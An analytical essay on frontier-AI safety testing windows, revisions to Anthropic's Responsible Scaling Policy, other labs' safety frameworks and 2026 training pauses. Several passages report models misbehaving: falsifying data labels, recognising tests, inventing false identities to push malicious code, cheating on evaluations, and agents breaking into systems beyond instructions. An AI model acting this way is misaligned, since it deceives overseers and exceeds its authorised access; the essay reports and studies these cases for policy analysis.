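A late report leaves outsiders unable to check the tests during the weeks when millions of people start using the model, though the developer may still have tested on time.

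### How long outside testers have had

Developers seldom publish how long their own staff spent on safety tests, so most of the available figures are for outside testers. The six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from the Financial Times, and the three-day figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's system card. The other figures in the table are ones miclchen collected with Claude's help and then spot-checked. The table includes only cases in which someone disclosed the testing period.

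| Model | Released | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various | About six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various | Up to ten weeks |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | Six days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | Seven days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
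| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo, UK AISI | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | Three days |

Testing time fell sharply after GPT-4 but has not fallen steadily since. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from days to weeks during 2025. The most recent entries in the table are short again, but they involve other testers, so they don't show that METR's access shrank. Of the listed models released since the EU published its code in July 2025, only GPT-5 could have met the 20-day standard. METR received access to it four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks on the evaluation.

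If there is a race to the top on testing time, Anthropic does not clearly lead it, and OpenAI has at times given outside testers longer. None of the testers of Anthropic's models in the table had much more than a week, and Anthropic described the timing for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice." Anthropic may have spent longer on its own tests. For example, it had Mythos-class models for about four months before making them generally available.

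### More tests in less time

Some evidence supports OpenAI's argument about automation. Apollo had a near-final version of Astra for three days and could run large numbers of automated tests on two of those days. In one test, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs when asked to label data for a study of AI welfare. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. A team with only 100 runs would have had about a one-in-six chance of seeing Astra do this at all. OpenAI also had Astra redo the next step in 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, a number few teams could have checked by hand in 2023. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol.

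But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment. Apollo had little time to test the model, and Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, mentioned in about half of the samples that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved well because it recognised a test. Finding out whether a model would act differently outside a test takes new experiments, and automation has not yet made those quick to design.

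Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 for testing on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card and launched the model anyway on 5 February.

When OpenAI released Astra, UK AISI was also still running experiments to find out whether the model would attack open-source software projects outside its assignment in a real setting. Astra had sometimes done so in simulated hacking exercises, for example by inventing false identities to get malicious code accepted. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercise might not be real.

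Extra days would not solve every problem. METR (2026) had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. It tried to estimate the length of tasks that Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by finding source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust, and relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

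METR was more worried about a future model that misbehaved less openly, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that testing before release would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to settle whether this had happened.

Testing can become faster and less adequate at the same time. A fixed set of tests that once took a month may now take a day, but the most important tests get harder to design as models learn to recognise them. Published testing times can't show whether the gain in speed has outweighed the added difficulty, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tests a developer skipped.

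### Who gets in, and what they see

Evaluators also need to know that the model they test is the one people will use. METR had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and AISI tested an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early versions, some with fewer safeguards. When the Financial Times raised the issue in 2025, OpenAI said the versions it tested were basically identical to those it launched. Charnock and colleagues point out that a longer testing period makes this problem worse, since the developer may keep changing the model while outsiders study it. To give outsiders a long test of the final model, a developer would have to stop changing it and delay its release until they finished.

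Comparing companies is difficult because three of the five have disclosed so little:

| Developer | Disclosed time for outside testers since 2024 | In METR's early-2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three working days to eight days | Yes |
| OpenAI | Three days to about ten weeks | Yes |
| Google | "A number of weeks," for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 | Yes |
| Meta | None in miclchen's list | Yes |
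| xAI | None in miclchen's list | No |

The last column refers to an exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For a month, METR studied the risk that AI agents used inside the four participating companies might act against their developers' intentions. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than testing one model at its public release.

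Testing tied to public release can come too late, because a company may use a model internally for months beforehand. annawang suggests that the law require a minimum wait before a company uses a powerful new model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. If only one developer adopted a 90-day wait, it would lose the use of its best model for about as long as the median lead in Epoch's data.

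More access would not make the evaluators fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

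Outside testing of Anthropic's models continued in 2026. Anthropic reported that METR had tested Mythos 5 and, in September, that METR had tested Fable 5.1. It also reported that AISI had tested Opus 5's hacking abilities. But The Next Web reported in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that the company launched this model on 1 September without first giving AISI access to it. Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access and has not publicly explained the decision.

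Politics may explain this better than competition does. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, though only weeks earlier AISI had tested Astra before its release. In October, the British government said its access would continue, Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews by the US government, so outsiders may see xAI's models earlier than its publication record suggests.

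### Whether rivals' launches shorten testing

The best-known case began on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and moved staff and computing power from other projects to ChatGPT. OpenAI then moved the planned launch of GPT-5.2 from later in December to 9 December, according to a Verge report relayed by iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red' [Report]* (2025). The model came out on 11 December.

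Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but was not the reason for its timing. Executives said that some customers had been testing the model for several weeks. Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that this would mean OpenAI had finished it before the code red. Simo also said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that it has followed its safety protocols.

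These accounts are compatible, because a company can finish a model early and still move its launch forward when a rival pulls ahead. But the customers were businesses such as Notion and Shopify, which were testing how well the model worked, so their several weeks of access are little evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities. Some employees reportedly wanted to delay the launch, but according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*, they wanted to develop the model further. The episode is good evidence that a rival's launch can change OpenAI's schedule, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI cut safety testing to launch sooner.

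Anthropic's launches that winter give mixed evidence on whether competition shortens safety testing. AISI began testing Opus 4.5 five days before Google released Gemini 3 Pro and continued for eight days, so Google's launch did not end that test early. Less than three months later, AISI had only three working days with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. There is no report that Anthropic moved its launch to match OpenAI's, though the shared date makes that easy to suspect.

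Competing developers now often release models within days of each other. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI released Astra, and both companies launched new models on 22 September 2026. This puts pressure on developers to shorten the final stage before a launch, when outsiders can test a near-final version.

Astra's history suggests that tests can be short for reasons other than a rival's launch. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had delayed the model because of its hacking abilities, according to The Next Web (2026). Although OpenAI had accepted that delay over a danger it had found itself, Apollo still got only three days to test the model.

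## Safety commitments and how they were revised

Written promises are easier to assess than testing times, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new, while outsiders rarely know why a developer stopped testing when it did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework of its kind, has the longest record, with nine versions. It once included a promise to stop training if safety work fell behind.

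### The promise to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each level specified the safeguards required for models with certain capabilities. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to have security that would make the model hard for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal. Before deploying one, it had to have experts test the model and find that they could not get seriously dangerous help from it.

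The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build models faster than it could protect them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic promised to test a model whenever its effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as extra computing power, had grown fourfold. The tests had to trigger a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, so a model that narrowly avoided a warning could grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the danger line. If a test triggered a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop training until they were, unless it could show that the test had been too cautious.

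A footnote ruled out the argument that a model was acceptable because other companies' models were just as dangerous. Anthropic would loosen its rules in response to rivals only in an "extreme emergency," such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, and only in consultation with governments. A company that kept this promise would have stopped even with a competitor close behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that does this loses the race.

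### Looser rules before level 3

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and admitted some small failures (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one area around the sixfold safety margin. Nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the margin and extended the maximum time between rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left too little time to improve the tests.

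That version also widened the emergency exception concerning rivals, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the old and new policies by Williams and Freund, published by the research organisation GovAI. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The promise had therefore become conditional on competitors' behaviour 16 months before Anthropic openly gave it up. The new exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic's changelog does not list it among the version's notable changes.

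Anthropic changed two more rules shortly before level 3 came into force. It had promised to work out its tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that run its models. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards.

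Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting biological weapons advice from an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through tricks that defeat the safeguards than through theft. The argument is reasonable and has nothing to do with competition, but the timing matches a warning sign from the first section, a company loosening a rule just as the rule begins to constrain it. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a defence of the later rewrite, adds that some people had understood the standard to require protection even against skilled staff with authorised access. He thinks such protection was unrealistic in the time available. If those people had read the old rule correctly, Anthropic could not have met it on schedule.

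### What the old promise changed

The old policy most clearly affected the product. Level 3 required strong protection against jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers developed filters that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Other staff then had to make the filters cheap enough to run, deal with complaints about blocked requests, decide which customers deserved exemptions and get cloud providers to apply the same rules. Karnofsky doubts that the company would have managed all this without something like the RSP, but he is less sure that it was the best use of so much effort.

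The policy also put the burden of proof on the company. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that its best model was too weak to help a novice build a biological weapon, though it could not show that the model was dangerous either. The policy required Anthropic to assume the model was dangerous, so it added the safeguards, and in this case the promise did constrain a release.

There is no public case of the promise stopping a training run. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, once thought it had a substantial chance of eventually forcing a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question, and by early 2026 the market probability was about zero, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

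The promise might have mattered more at the next thresholds. If Anthropic declared that a model could greatly speed up AI research or help a state-backed team design new biological weapons, its own rules would require protections it could not build quickly. Karnofsky says that as these thresholds came closer, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models were not that capable. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

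A lower threshold covered models that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that this possibility was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold.

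### What version 3.0 replaced it with

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The old policy presented both as Anthropic's obligations.

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is largest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that not even a government could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that the developer be able to stop its own staff, including the chief executive, from misusing the system. For itself, Anthropic promises research projects on security, central records of its AI development, systematic checks on how its models behave and public reports on the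 results. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations if other developers do not.

In return, the company took on three new duties:

- It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. These are public aims and not firm commitments.
- It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports have to cover unreleased models if they pose significant extra risk, which the documents that come with a new product often miss. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals are dangerous too, it has to compare itself with them and explain what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must then approve the report.
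- It must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Reviewers may have no financial stake in Anthropic.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate between 2018 and 2024, into one. Anthropic estimated in an earlier version of the policy that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years of progress in one would mean growth of about 1,000-fold.

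Appendix A contains what is left of the promise to pause:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it would delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection | Yes |
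| There is strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first row is a promise to use a lead to be more cautious, and the second is a promise to cooperate with careful rivals. Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive, which is the situation Anthropic is most likely to face.

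The appendix also reverses the burden of proof. Under the old rules, doubt about a model led to more safeguards. Now Anthropic has to wait only if it has evidence about its rivals, and it concedes it will often lack that evidence. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September could supply some of it, if other companies let them in. Karnofsky himself thinks both the benefits and the drawbacks of these promises are "pretty low."

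Later revisions were smaller. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 3.1 (April 2026) clarified that the threshold refers to the overall pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. It also confirmed that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed the Trust to request outside reviews and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 (May) rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

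Anthropic has met some of its roadmap goals. In October, nearly three months early, it finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The system was meant to find at least as much as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding when it set that goal. A newer goal, more closely related to racing, is to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

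### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. In the new policy, Anthropic likewise argues that inaction risks leaving the field to less careful companies. It added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

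Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement: thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and one company could not meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible."

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025. He gives design flaws in the old commitments as the main reason, and says that neither a sudden rise in danger nor new disappointment with politics prompted the change. His most interesting argument is that there is a long period when a company can no longer prove that a model is safe but can't yet prove to anyone else that it is dangerous. Anthropic had been in this position with biological weapons for nine months, and a large controlled trial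 had not settled the question. He expects that if Anthropic paused as soon as it could no longer prove safety, it would look alarmist, its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire, and governments would do nothing.

As in his earlier writing, he argues that some rivals want to race and that a company in the lead is better placed to propose a truce. He does not rule out a future pause and has written privately about when one would be right, but he does not trust anyone to define those circumstances in advance.

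His argument about timing is strong, but it depends on how hard the company tries to change what governments believe. I.M.J. McInnis, a reader of his post, objected that Anthropic was partly responsible for political will, and that Amodei could help create it by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Williams and Freund likewise thought Anthropic's efforts on regulation fell short of what its own reasoning required. About seven months after the rewrite, Amodei did call for the industry to slow down.

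Competition and unworkable rules are also harder to separate than Karnofsky suggests. By his own account, Anthropic could have followed the rules for the next thresholds by pausing, perhaps for years, or by selling its models only in very limited settings. He rejected this mainly because others would not do the same. The ambiguity of the tests, however, would have been a problem even for a company with no rivals.

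### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic always reserved the right to change the policy with its board's approval, and it followed that procedure. The dispute is about how firmly it had led people to believe it was committed.

Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, that it was "unilaterally adopting" the RSP, and described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Habryka wrote in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

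Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing where the lines were and never said they wouldn't move. He had also argued from the start that the approach would work only if governments turned it into law. Karnofsky points out that he had long recommended escape clauses, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky was consistent. Karnofsky also says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, and of who made important plans because of those promises.

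Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, prefers the new policy, but in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

The 2023 wording supports the critics. It allowed one narrow exception and specifically ruled out the excuse that rivals were dangerous too. Anthropic changed the policy in the way it had promised to, but the change abandoned the promise that had made the policy worthwhile to many of its supporters.

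Even so, few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old rules. Habryka thought the rules had been unworkable from the start and Anthropic was right to drop them, but that people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz agreed that it was better to admit the change early than to abandon the rules just before a release. His main worry was trust, and he argued that Anthropic should now describe its plans as intentions and stop using the word "commitment." Trust matters for any later agreement to slow down, because a company that has dropped one promise to pause will find it harder to convince a rival that it will keep the next.

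Williams and Freund opposed the revision at first but became more favourable. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They preferred dropping it openly because they thought the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They still thought the revision made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They suggested that Anthropic could at least have guaranteed minimum staff or spending for its roadmap goals.

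Chris Painter of METR warned that without a threshold, danger might rise gradually, with no clear moment when people would notice that something had changed.

### Which changes competition explains

The main revisions fall into three groups, though Anthropic would dispute some of the labels:

| Version | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival is careless | Loosened because of competition |
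| 2.0 | Up to six months between rounds of tests, instead of three | Loosened because the rule was unworkable |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tightened |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosened because the rule was unworkable |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard excludes theft by staff with access | Loosened because the rule was unworkable; Anthropic says it was unnecessary |
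| 3.0 (February 2026) | Recommendations to the industry replace the promise to pause | Loosened for both reasons |
| 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports, including on some unreleased models | Tightened |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tightened |

Competition explains only two of the five changes that loosened the policy, including the most important one. Since 2025, the company has mostly tightened its rules about what it publishes and who checks it, and loosened its rules about what it may train or release. Better disclosure can help governments and the public put pressure on a developer, but it does not make the developer delay training or release.

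The wording of Anthropic's policy has so far been a poor guide to when the company pauses. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 left every existing safeguard in place, so it weakened only what Anthropic had promised to do later. The old promise to pause never led to a public pause in training, but in late November 2026, nine months after giving it up, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mowshowitz had expected the company to keep releasing models almost regardless of the risk, and he promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost.

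### Promises at other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, also made their caution depend on their rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause similar to Anthropic's to its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the RSP. Google DeepMind had gone further two months earlier. Its Frontier Safety Framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

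| Framework | What rivals would have to do | What the developer could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Be on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe | Loosen its rules, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of its own |
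| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, but announce this and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Be close behind, without proof that all of them are safe | Continue without meeting its recommendations to the industry |

OpenAI's clause is stricter than the one Anthropic had at the time. It applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, and OpenAI must also judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must still be more protective than the rival, which limits how far the two companies could lead each other to weaken their safeguards. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions.

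Meta's February 2025 framework included a promise to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the promise depend implicitly on rivals, because a model that only matches what a competitor already offers would not uniquely enable anything. Anthropic's 2023 footnote had ruled out this reasoning. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished framework and published one that August.

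When Anthropic dropped its promise, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. If they are right, these clauses only put into writing what each company would have done anyway.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The Charter suggested that this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. In the racing models, such a promise would end the contest just as it became most dangerous, and the leader could slow down without fear of being overtaken by OpenAI. But OpenAI would have to agree that its rival was both safety-conscious and close to success, and it has never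 announced that any company, including Anthropic, met that description.

OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on what it called superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Because the amount was fixed, it would have been a shrinking share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more chips. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after both of its leaders resigned. The company had not revised the pledge, so comparing its published documents would not have revealed the shortfall.

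## Models and training runs that developers held back

A developer that holds back a finished model gives its rivals time to catch up, and gives them more if it also restricts how its own staff use the model or delays training the next one. Because these decisions slow the developer down, they are more direct evidence of caution than a written policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have each made several such decisions, most of them in 2026.

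### Claude and GPT-4 in 2022

Anthropic had the first version of Claude by spring 2022 but did not deploy it until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed, which implies that Claude had been better than any model the public could use.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic introduced Claude to the public. GPT-4 then topped Epoch's index for about a year. Roughly twelve months before Claude's launch, Anthropic had an unreleased model that was better than any on the market, but the model it began selling was weaker than GPT-4.

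Caution explains only part of this reversal. OpenAI was already arranging tests of GPT-4 in August 2022, so any lead Anthropic had over OpenAI's internal models ended within months, whether or not it released Claude. By waiting, Anthropic mainly gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, though nobody can know whether Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did. The wait delayed the rush to build chatbots by at most about eight months, because ChatGPT set it off anyway.

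OpenAI also held GPT-4 back, for about seven months, and offered weaker models in the meantime. It was still far ahead when it released GPT-4. Both companies kept a strong model private in the same year, and the one with the longer lead kept its lead, as the D/e result would predict.

The early setback did not ruin Anthropic either. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion, compared with $6.7 billion for OpenAI, according to figures collected in the Chinese-language article *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026).

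### Four months with Mythos

Anthropic had its Mythos-class models from February 2026. In April, it gave access to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Constantin reported that no other outsiders could use the models until June. The models were very good at exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic waited for stronger safeguards against hacking before making them generally available.

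Epoch's scores allow a rough check of Amodei's estimate that this used up much of a lead of several months. Claude Fable 5 scored about 163 when Anthropic released it in June. The best public model in early February scored between 155 and 158. If Anthropic's models were already as good in February as in June, they were five to eight points ahead of any public model, or four to seven months ahead at the usual rate of progress. OpenAI had closed nearly all of that gap by 23 April, when it released GPT-5.5 Pro, so Anthropic's measured lead was less than a point when it released its own model.

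Amodei's claim therefore looks right for public models, and "a significant chunk" may even be an understatement. It is less certain when compared with what OpenAI had in private, because GPT-5.5 Pro must have existed for some time before its launch, and the February versions of Anthropic's models may have been weaker than the ones it released. The true lead could have been much shorter than several months.

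After GPT-5.5 Pro came out, Anthropic kept its own model from customers for almost seven more weeks, even though the two were about equally good. A company that cared only about its ranking would probably have released it in April.

During the four months it held Mythos back, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in late May. Each matched an OpenAI model that had been in first place a few months earlier. This roughly followed the policy that Gwern Branwen remembered Amodei describing in 2022. Customers seem to have accepted it. Anthropic's revenue was well above OpenAI's in the second quarter, which fell mostly within the delay, and by the end of July its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, by Liu's account. Anthropic might have earned more with Mythos on sale, but it still grew very quickly.

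Holding Mythos back had a real but temporary safety benefit. The partners had about two months to find and fix flaws before anyone could buy access to such a model, and the delay was worthwhile only if defenders used that time. By October, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at exploiting those flaws. Even if Anthropic had never released Mythos, attackers would probably have had something similar before the end of the year.

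### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI slowed its work twice in the second half of 2026 after AI agents went beyond their instructions, in some cases by breaking into computer systems or trying to. Unlike in the cases of 2022 and the spring of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its own research as well as delaying a product.

In July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools inside its research clusters, then checked each project before letting it restart. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes what followed. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on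 hold while it tried smaller ones. Much of the work on Astra, its next major model, was also waiting for more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment projects to those systems first.

OpenAI's safety framework required part of this. On 7 August, the company told Axios that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities and would slow development until it had suitable safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). As in Anthropic's original policy, doubt about a model's abilities was enough to trigger precautions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

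So a written rule held back OpenAI, a leading developer, in the same year that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The rewrite may well improve it, but OpenAI was also revising its rules just as they began to constrain it, which was the warning sign in Anthropic's case.

OpenAI wrote that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it did not put a figure on the total cost. It estimated that monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored work uses. With a fixed supply of chips for both, about a sixth would go to monitoring. Monitoring uses this computing power for as long as it continues, so it could eventually cost OpenAI more than the two-week pause.

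Anthropic did not slow down when OpenAI did. Four days before OpenAI's statement, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a "script flip," since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

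OpenAI lost very little by going more slowly. Anthropic had the highest public score when OpenAI began to slow down, so the delay postponed a public lead for OpenAI rather than ending one. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown, and Astra took first place on Epoch's index.

According to Liu, Sam Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Astra's success in September is therefore a poor measure of how much the pause set OpenAI back, because most of the effect would show up in models that came after Astra.

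Some commenters on the August announcement suspected marketing. Liu relayed a more specific worry, that other companies might start using safety to explain away training runs that had simply gone badly, which outsiders would have trouble detecting. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September, when heavy use of Astra led it to stop accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). When chips are that scarce, a developer that pauses a training run can use some of them to serve paying customers, so a pause may be a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Nothing suggests that this was OpenAI's reason for pausing, and a company inventing an excuse would be unlikely to choose one that drew attention to its own security failures.

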